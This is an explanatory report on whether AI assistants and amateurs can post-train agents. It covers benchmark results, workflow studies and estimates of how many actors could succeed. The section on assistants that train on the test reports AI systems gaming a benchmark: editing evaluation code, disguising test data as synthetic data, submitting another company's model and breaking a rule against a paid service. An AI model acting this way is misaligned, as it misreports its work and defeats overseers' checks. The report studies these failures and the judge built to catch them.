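In the best-known test, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), assistants got a small base model, one H100, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. They got no starter code, training data or settings, and couldn't ask anyone for help. The 28 combinations paired four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The overall score gives more weight to the benchmarks on which the models' official instruction-tuned versions improve least over the base models.

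| Models, March 2026 | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5% |
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by the best assistant, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official instruction-tuned versions | 51.1% |

The assistant tripled the starting score, but a fairer baseline is the 18.1% that untrained models scored with examples in the prompt. Under the benchmark's weighting, more than a third of the assistant's gain came from function calling, where a model has to write one tool call in exactly the right form. On the other six benchmarks together, its models did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples. Another quarter of the gain came from multiple-choice science questions, where scores rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, about the 25% expected from random guessing. Much of what the models learned was therefore probably how to answer in the required format, which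 Rank and colleagues expect to be enough for scores of around 30%.

Assistants did beat the official models on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. Another run took Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for the official release. Google and Hugging Face were training general-purpose models, while the assistants had only one test to prepare for. That kind of target also suits an amateur. A third win, 33% against 31% on the science questions, could easily be chance.

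### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published a condensed log of Claude Opus 4.5 training Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, the set of programming problems:

1. The assistant wrote a list of seven tasks, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the untrained model on 20 problems. The model solved none.
2. It searched the web for programming examples and wrote a script for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. The script discarded examples that contained any of more than 70 function names from the test.
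3. It started training on 203,178 examples. Almost six hours later the run was 38% complete and hit a time limit.
4. With less than four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and doubled the batch size. This run finished.
5. The evaluation crashed because a configuration file was missing. The assistant worked out which file it needed and downloaded it, and the trained model scored 28.7% on 150 problems.
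6. With 48 minutes left, it trained again on up to 30,000 examples. The new model scored 37.3%, and the assistant submitted it.

The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in assistant fees, plus up to about $30 for the GPU. The assistant handled the installation problems and error messages that often stop beginners. Its most wasteful mistake was elementary. According to the progress display, the first training run would have taken almost 15 hours, longer than the assistant had in total, and anyone who checked the display early on could have stopped the run.

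The final score isn't strictly a held-out result, because the assistant could run the benchmark as often as it liked while choosing its settings. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang et al., 2026) analysed 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and counted an average of 13.8 evaluations in each. Picking the highest-scoring version can add a few points by luck, but it can't explain a rise from 0% to 37%.

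Lim and colleagues call the assistants reliable at carrying out training, but by their own count only 900 of the 1,338 runs started any training. Reliability varied a lot between assistants. Qwen3 Max, for example, often stopped within three hours without producing usable weights. The program around the model mattered too. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. In OpenCode, a free alternative, it scored only 7.7%, barely above the untrained models. A beginner who tried one bad combination could draw the wrong conclusion about AI assistance.

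### How fast the scores have risen

Newer assistants score much higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of what Opus 4.6 reached about six months later. The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML reports 27.9% for the best assistant. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.0%. Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark's team has changed the rules to stop cheating.

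### Assistants that train on the test

In Rank and colleagues' first trials, one assistant edited the evaluation software to raise its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. The team responded with explicit rules and a second AI system that reads each run's code. If it finds cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score.

Some of the assistants added later also cheated, and the judge raised 23 flags against five of them. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the whole science test and repeated it ten times in its training data. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data that it labelled synthetic, and in one case added "_custom" to the function names. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model, so it submitted Qwen's official one and explained this in a note in its script. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that the rules forbade it to generate training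 data with OpenAI's service. At seven hours it used the service for this anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context.

Some violations look more like carelessness. The function-calling test is available online in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it without recognising that it was the test, a mistake a beginner could also make.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable assistants break the rules more often, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so their evidence is mixed. The problem persists in newer models. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but went back to Opus 4.6, because the newer models either gave very uneven results or contaminated their training data, for instance with test questions.

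The benchmark's team released version 1.1 in July 2026 to harden it against reward hacking, and version 1.2 has a separate judge for improper use of paid AI services. *BAITBENCH* notes that users have reported far less cheating from *autoresearch*, a popular project by Andrej Karpathy in which an assistant improves the initial training of a small language model. That project supplies working scripts instead of a nearly empty folder, which may leave less reason to cheat. Fewer people may also have checked it for cheating.

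For an amateur, this kind of cheating is worse than a crash because it produces an excellent score. The simplest protection is to keep the final test tasks on a machine the assistant can't reach and run them once, at the end.

### Can assistants do the reinforcement learning?

PostTrainBench provides little evidence about RL, because the assistants hardly used it. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models used GRPO, always after a round of fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. None of the seven benchmarks requires the trained model to act over many steps and read the results of its tools.

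*Agent^2 RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tests AI coding assistants on six training tasks, the hardest of which require a complete RL loop with fresh attempts in a live environment. The best result came on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where one assistant raised a model's success rate from 5.97% to 93.28% by training it to imitate examples and then running GRPO.

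ALFWorld is an unusually favorable case. The simulator is free and fast, a program checks success, and researchers have used it for years, so the assistant had probably seen similar training code. On DeepSearchQA, which requires web research, the best improvement was 2.75 points, within the noise of the test. RL with fresh attempts gave the best final model only on ALFWorld, while supervised methods did best on the other five tasks.

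The results also depended heavily on which language model did the engineering. With the same surrounding program, changing the model raised the improvement on interactive tasks from almost nothing to 78 points. An amateur with a weak assistant might conclude that a task is impossible when a better assistant could do it.

### Written workflows

Some of an expert's knowledge can be written as instructions for an assistant to follow, like the recipes some training services now write for coding agents. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants a set of workflows for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. The assistant must check the test's format before it builds a dataset, run a small trial before a full training run, and use one fixed training library. After each round, it reads 15 random answers, decides whether the main fault lies in the data, the training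 or the way the model is run, and logs what it will try next.

| Assistant | PostTrainBench score alone | With workflows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1% | 19.6% |

The gains for GPT-5.4 are uncertain. When Rank and colleagues repeated their tests, the model's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two single runs would often differ by three or four points. DeepSeek's gain of more than seven points is more convincing and suggests that weaker assistants benefit most from written advice.

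The workflows also prevented simple errors. When Yu and colleagues removed the evaluation instructions, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. The overall scores are harder to interpret, because removing the training, evaluation or planning instructions left the assistant with a lower score than it got with no workflows. Partial instructions may hurt performance, or seven tasks may be too few to measure the effect.

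### Teaching a smaller model to do the training

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to train this knowledge into the assistant's weights. They turned published research into 281 practice tasks and recorded frontier models training small models on them. They discarded sessions in which the frontier model cheated, made known mistakes or failed to improve the small model, and trained two open-weight Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324.

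| Assistant | Completed a training run | Improved the model | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 7.7% |
| The same, after practice | 24 of 28 | 15 of 28 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 of 28 | 11 of 28 | 13.1% |
| The same, after practice | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 30.0% |

Before practice, the smaller Qwen model completed training in ten settings but improved the score in only one. After practice, the 35-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-5.5 (27.8%) and the much larger GLM-5.2 (29.5%) in the same tests. Gao and colleagues gave every assistant the workflows from Yu and colleagues and a collection of useful datasets, but a weaker GPU than the official benchmark uses, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the official ones.

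The result matters for oversight as well as convenience, because an amateur using such an assistant wouldn't depend on a company that could refuse or record the request. At 4 bits per weight, a 35-billion-parameter model takes about 17.5 GB, so it could run on a 32 GB gaming card. Gao and colleagues have also published their training data. For now the assistant's abilities are narrow. Its practice tasks resemble PostTrainBench's, and Gao and colleagues say these tasks don't cover the longer projects involved in training agents.

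### What a person can add

Assistants working alone rarely change their approach. Lim and colleagues compared 3,557 pairs of successive training runs and found that the assistant changed the training method, data source or sequence of stages in only 74 (2.1%). The initial approach depended more on the assistant than on the task. Claude Code usually trained all the model's weights, while Codex CLI usually trained an adapter or something similar.

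Extra help improved Claude Code's results but didn't get it to change strategy. Lim and colleagues gave it an experiment journal, a library of training know-how and a second AI agent to review its results. With this help it closed 75% of the gap between the untrained and official models, up from 49%. It followed all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details, such as settings and output format, but none of the 21 about changing strategy. On HumanEval, the reviewer repeatedly recommended RL, but Claude Code never ran the RL script it wrote.

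A person then told the assistant, partway through a run, to switch strategy. This scored higher on all three benchmarks tested, by up to 17.44 points, than letting the assistant continue from the same checkpoint with the same time left. That is encouraging for beginners, because the reviewer had already come up with the idea of RL and the assistant mainly needed someone to insist on it. A beginner can see that scores have stopped rising, ask for three alternatives and tell the assistant to try one. The experiment doesn't show whether a beginner would think to do this or pick a good alternative.

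None of these studies measured how much an assistant helps a novice. Personal accounts such as *My first Vibe RL experience* describe working with an assistant, but they can't show what the person would have achieved without one. A proper trial would give beginners the same training task with and without an assistant, then score their models on tasks that neither they nor the assistant had seen. The assistant's typical mistakes do give some idea of what a beginner might miss.

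| Assistant's mistake | What a beginner would see |
|---|---|
| Starts a run that can't finish in time | A progress display with too many hours on it |
| Leaves no usable model | An error when loading it |
| Gets the end-of-answer setting wrong | Answers that ramble on, with no obvious cause |
| Trains on too little data | A disappointing score |
| Keeps refining a method that has stalled | Scores that no longer rise |
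| Trains on the test | An excellent score |

Some of these mistakes are common even among frontier models with written workflows. In 100 sessions that Gao and colleagues sampled, 23 had the end-of-answer fault, 22 used too little data and 4 produced no final model. In another 100 sessions with specific warnings about these mistakes, the numbers fell to 14, 3 and 0. A beginner who pastes in a good list of warnings can therefore prevent some mistakes without being able to diagnose them.

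A beginner can also get help with the last row of the table by asking a second assistant to check the first one's code for test data. Rank and colleagues used an ordinary coding assistant as their judge and published its instructions, which are about a page long. The judge also makes mistakes, and it only checks for violations that its instructions describe.

A second assistant is less useful when the goal itself is wrong. PostTrainBench supplies a finished test, and the assistant only has to raise the score. In an amateur's project, someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. An assistant that writes both the reward function and the test can build the same misunderstanding into both. An accountant who trains a bookkeeping agent may know nothing about GRPO, but can still open 20 of the agent's ledgers and find the wrong entries.

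## How many actors can realistically succeed?

Nobody has counted how many people have tried to train an agent with RL, or how many have succeeded. An estimate has to start from indirect evidence, such as software downloads and published models, and most of this evidence is not a count of people.

### Downloads, uploads and customers

Download counts give the highest figures, but they can far exceed the number of people doing RL. In March 2026 Hugging Face listed 3.0 million downloads a month for its own library, TRL, about 363,000 for Tinker's software and 102,000 for verl. Test systems and rented machines often reinstall a library each time they start, so a thousand projects that each install TRL 100 times a day would account for all 3 million. Many of TRL's more than 75 training methods also aren't RL, and other tools, such as Unsloth, are built on it. verl has more GitHub stars, which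 users give to projects they like, than TRL (20,200 versus 17,800), although TRL has about 30 times as many downloads.

Published models are a poor guide too. Hugging Face's website listed 91 models with the tag "GRPO" in about April 2025. The first 30 entries contained only about 12 distinct models, and ten of those entries were compressed copies of the same 1-billion-parameter model. One person can also upload many models. *GRPO / GCPO / AGRO checkpoints*, by Thunderous77, contains 47 versions of one small model from three experiments. But the list also omits private models and uploaders who didn't use the tag, and it is too old to include most agent projects.

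Figures from environment hubs are closer to a count of people. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) reported in February that more than 250 creators had made over 1,000 environments, which users had downloaded more than 100,000 times. By June, Prime Intellect's *Post-Training Nemotron 3 on Lab* (2026) advertised over 2,500 environments. The creator count includes some people who only wanted to test models, not train them, and people with valuable private data are unlikely to publish an environment built on it. More than 500 people had applied to the company's RL residency by October 2025, but they may not all have had the skill to train models.

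Customer counts from training services are probably the best evidence. Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, reports in its profile *Prime Intellect* that hundreds of users had run more than 10,000 training jobs on Prime Intellect's service, Lab, by May 2026. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, users ran an average of about 11 to 50 jobs each, so the number of runs greatly overstates the number of people. Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* (2026) describes the users as researchers, startups and "frontier teams", and some of those are not amateurs. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports over 6,000 customers, but that includes people who only rent GPUs or run finished models. None of these figures covers people training at home or through another company.

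Surveys of developers and machine-learning engineers can help estimate the size of the pool. The research firm SlashData estimated that there were about 47 million software developers worldwide in 2025. Surveys are less useful for counting attempts at reinforcement learning, because someone who reports having fine-tuned a model may have used only supervised fine-tuning.

### From programmers to successful agents

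The table gives a rough one-year estimate based on these traces, counting a small team as one actor. Every number in it is an assumption. "Trying" means starting at least one training run in which a model uses tools over several turns.

| Stage | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the programming skill | 1 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Share of them who try | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |
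| Share of those who finish a run | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Share of finishers with a held-out gain | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Share of those who beat available agents | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The first row gives the share of developers who know enough Python and Linux to follow a training recipe on a rented machine, assumed to be between 2% and 20%. The second row gives the number who try, estimated at between 1,000 and 50,000. Fewer than 1,000 is hard to believe because one service had hundreds of users within a few months, even allowing for the professionals among them. The upper figure is much less certain because people who train privately leave few traces.

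The success rates are based on a handful of cases. Five of Wang's six recipes ran and two of those five worked, but Wang had more skill and better hardware than most amateurs. Of the projects described earlier, the email agent is the only one that probably beat everything available, and most of those projects had gone well enough to publish. The low end of the last row is therefore far below one in ten.

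Multiplying the low values together gives two successful actors at the third level, and multiplying the high values gives 2,000. Both extremes are unlikely, because they require every assumption to be wrong in the same direction. If the assumptions are independent, and each pair of values is a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is

width = √(w₁² + w₂² + …), where w = log₁₀(high ÷ low)

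The five widths for the third level are 1.00, 0.70, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, which combine to about 1.48. The top of the range is then about 30 times the bottom instead of 1,000 times.

| Actors in one year | All low | All high | More likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,700 to 29,000 |
| Finish a run | 500 | 40,000 | 1,100 to 19,000 |
| Get a held-out gain | 100 | 20,000 | 300 to 6,300 |
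| Beat available agents | 2 | 2,000 | 12 to 350 |
| Come near the frontier | 0 | 2 | Probably 0 |

The last row is a separate judgement. No amateur project described so far came close to the frontier, and the high value is simply an assumption that one in a thousand of the most optimistic third-level group would. The row also excludes anyone who downloads an excellent model and improves it slightly, since the resulting agent's position would be due to the company that built the model.

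The estimate depends most on the size of the skilled pool. With the other inputs at mid-range, increasing the pool from 1 million to 10 million people raises the number of third-level successes from 20 to 200, while increasing the share who finish a run from 50% to 80% raises it only from 50 to 80. Software that prevents crashes would therefore add fewer successes than a change that brought in many more people. AI coding assistants might bring them in, although newcomers who depend on an assistant would probably succeed less often than existing programmers.

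The estimate also assumes that very few skilled people try. Most have no reason to, because they can download or rent a better agent than they could train. If everyone in the pool tried and did as well as the volunteers, between 100,000 and 4 million would get a held-out gain, and between 2,000 and 400,000 would beat the available agents. Those figures are too high, because volunteers are usually better prepared and choose tasks that suit RL. Still, lack of motive may limit the numbers more than lack of skill does. If people suddenly had a reason to train agents, for example because commercial providers withdrew theirs, the count could rise quickly even if no one gained new skills.

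### Open to anyone, or less accessible every year

Thinking Machines Lab presents training as no longer needing a specialist team. It says that before its Tinker service, customers had to hire infrastructure staff, find GPUs and debug failed runs. It also says that no earlier service let anyone apply the full range of training methods to their own data "with just a few lines of code". It describes Tinker as giving everyone the kind of interface that leading laboratories use internally. The company believes few people customised models because the tools were poor, not because customising had little value.

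Lambert, however, warned in November 2026 that rising resource needs are making complete frontier post-training less accessible. His warning applies to the full process, which has more parts than it did in 2022. The standard recipe then was to train a model on human examples, train a second model to predict human preferences, and then run RL. In the 2026 recipe that Lambert describes, a developer trains a separate specialist model for each field, with its own SFT and RL, and then distils all the specialists into one final model. Each specialist needs its own environments, and many of those need other models as graders because no program can check the work. Safety monitoring requires still more computing. OpenAI has estimated that its own monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

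Even a small version is expensive. OpenRSI, a project that tests whether AI agents can develop models, lists a post-training task covering five fields at 20,864 H100-hours per run. At $2 per H100-hour, close to the rate tsnewnami paid for the GitHub agent, one run would cost about $42,000. An enthusiast might be able to afford one run, but not the failed runs that come before a successful one.

These two views are about different levels of success. Thinking Machines Lab is right that far more people can now start and finish a run, and a customer with good data may improve results on held-out tasks or even get the best agent for a narrow job. For example, Sacra reports that the financial company Ramp used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. In the two companies' own case study, the model was 4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 and 27% faster. Lambert's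 argument is about agents that are strong at nearly everything, which need environments, graders and computing time that a few lines of code don't supply. More people can train agents even as the gap between their agents and the best ones grows.

Hosted access can also shrink. Lab began with a shared LoRA service that charged by the token, which suited small experiments. By October 2026 that service no longer accepted new runs, and customers had to pay by the GPU-hour or rent a dedicated cluster. Someone with a slow environment now pays for the time the GPUs sit idle.

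### What a company did with 1,700 tasks

A project by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, falls between an amateur's run and complete frontier post-training. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes how Surge further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model with 1 trillion parameters, using only RL on 1,700 tasks. The agent had to change a real codebase in 1,000 of the tasks and produce something on the command line in the other 700. Experts wrote every task and its hidden tests.

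The reward combined partial credit with a strict condition:

reward = share of new requirements met, or 0 if any test of existing behaviour fails

An agent that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, but an agent that broke something that had worked before scored 0, even if it met all 12. This rule prevented agents from gaining points by damaging the rest of the program.

Much of the method would be familiar to an amateur. The team trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter, used open-source software, gave the agent only a command line and compared eight attempts at each task. The run had 108 rounds of 128 attempts, or about 13,800 attempts, fewer than Alshehri's Wikipedia agent made. The table shows the share of tasks solved on the first attempt.

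| Test | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (very large projects) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Some of these gains are weak evidence on their own. On SWE-Marathon, the model solved one task before training and four more after, and Terminal-Bench 4 is mostly a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3. Taken together, the results are convincing. The team chose the final checkpoint in advance, and four of the tests came out after it had collected the training tasks. If the results of those four tests are pooled, with the two Terminal-Bench versions counted once, a gain this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. The comparison is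 only with the starting model, so it doesn't show how close the trained agent came to the leading laboratories' best.

So little training was enough partly because the starting model was already close to success. Its median failed attempt at a DeepSWE task still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case it met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it was better at finishing the job, for instance by testing what the specification asked for instead of what it had already built. An amateur with a 7-billion-parameter model usually starts much further from success.

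Surge AI's experiment used 64 H200 GPUs, which an individual could in principle rent, and Tinker also offers models as large as the one it trained. The expert-written tasks would be harder for an individual to replace. If each took an expert one working day, which is a guess, all 1,700 would take one person about seven years. Free environments exist in similar numbers, but many have faulty tests. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that expert-written tasks matter, and the experiment didn't include a comparison run on cheaper tasks, so it can't show how much the experts added. It does show that a company can improve a strong open-weight agent without complete frontier post-training, a possibility Lambert's argument leaves open.

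### Proposals to allow only tools

The number of successful actors matters particularly for proposals that would allow powerful AI as a tool but not as an agent. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many separate systems, each doing a limited task, could provide the benefits of very advanced AI without a single agent pursuing goals of its own.

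Later versions respond to language models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, mainly proposes building a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, stating its uncertainty, but would not act in the world. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and called for legal limits, including caps on computing power and strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Powerful tools without that combination would remain available.

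Such rules are easiest to apply to large developers. But if a permitted tool has downloadable weights, someone else could train it to act. A defender of the rules might reply that most people outside the large companies lack the skill to do this, which would protect the policy.

The skill barrier could protect only against agents built from future, stronger tools, because Kimi K2.7 Code and other open-weight agents are already on people's computers and no later rule can recall them. Turning a tool into a basic agent also doesn't always take training. A program can run the commands a model suggests and return the results, which is how Dan's untrained terminal agent worked. Training makes such an agent more reliable, but an amateur could start by training it to imitate recorded attempts from existing agents, which takes less skill than RL. A cap on computing power aimed at the largest developers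 would not affect a run on two rented GPUs.

A government could instead ban the release of strong weights. According to *my bets on open models mid 2026*, a summary of Lambert's forecasts, Lambert considers bans on open models impossible to implement in practice. He predicts that if the United States banned models above some level of computing power, another country would eventually train and release them, and Americans would use them with less oversight. An international agreement could prove this prediction wrong.

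### When one success is enough

Even a low success rate may not protect a policy if others can copy the first success. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 300 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The successful builder can then publish the weights, so others can use the model without the skill to train it. Copies can appear quickly. On Hugging Face's list of GRPO models, one 1-billion-parameter model was dated 2 February, and all ten of its compressed copies were dated the next day.

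The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but amateurs use the same few base models, libraries, guides and coding assistants, so their attempts can fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's base models are good enough for some task. If they are, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and if they aren't, every attempt fails. A single attempt still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success in 300 falls from 95% to 10%. When a better base model comes out or someone fixes a common fault, many attempts may start to succeed in the same month.

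The number also depends on what counts as success. An amateur could plausibly have a 1% chance of beating available agents at a narrow job, but another good email assistant doesn't threaten a tool-only policy. If the concern is an agent near the frontier, an amateur's chance is far lower. At one in 100,000, 300 attempts would have only a 0.3% chance of producing even one success. A narrow agent could still do serious harm if its job were something like breaking into computers, so the threshold depends on the task as well as on general ability.

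Copying has limits too. A company that trains an agent on its own data has good reason to keep the agent private. A very large model is easy to copy but hard to run, because a trillion parameters take up 500 GB even at 4 bits each. Most people would need a hosting company, which could refuse to run the model.

Finally, a barrier that eventually fails may still buy time. If attempts continue at a steady rate,

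average wait for the first success = 1 ÷ (attempts per year × p)

At 300 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, the average wait for a success is four months. If the work is ten times as hard and the success rate is 0.1%, the wait is three years and four months. In that time, software companies could repair weaknesses that such an agent would exploit, and governments could agree on rules for hosting companies, but the delay is of little use if nobody prepares. The wait would probably be shorter in practice, because AI assistants are improving quickly at training models, which is likely to raise the success rate.
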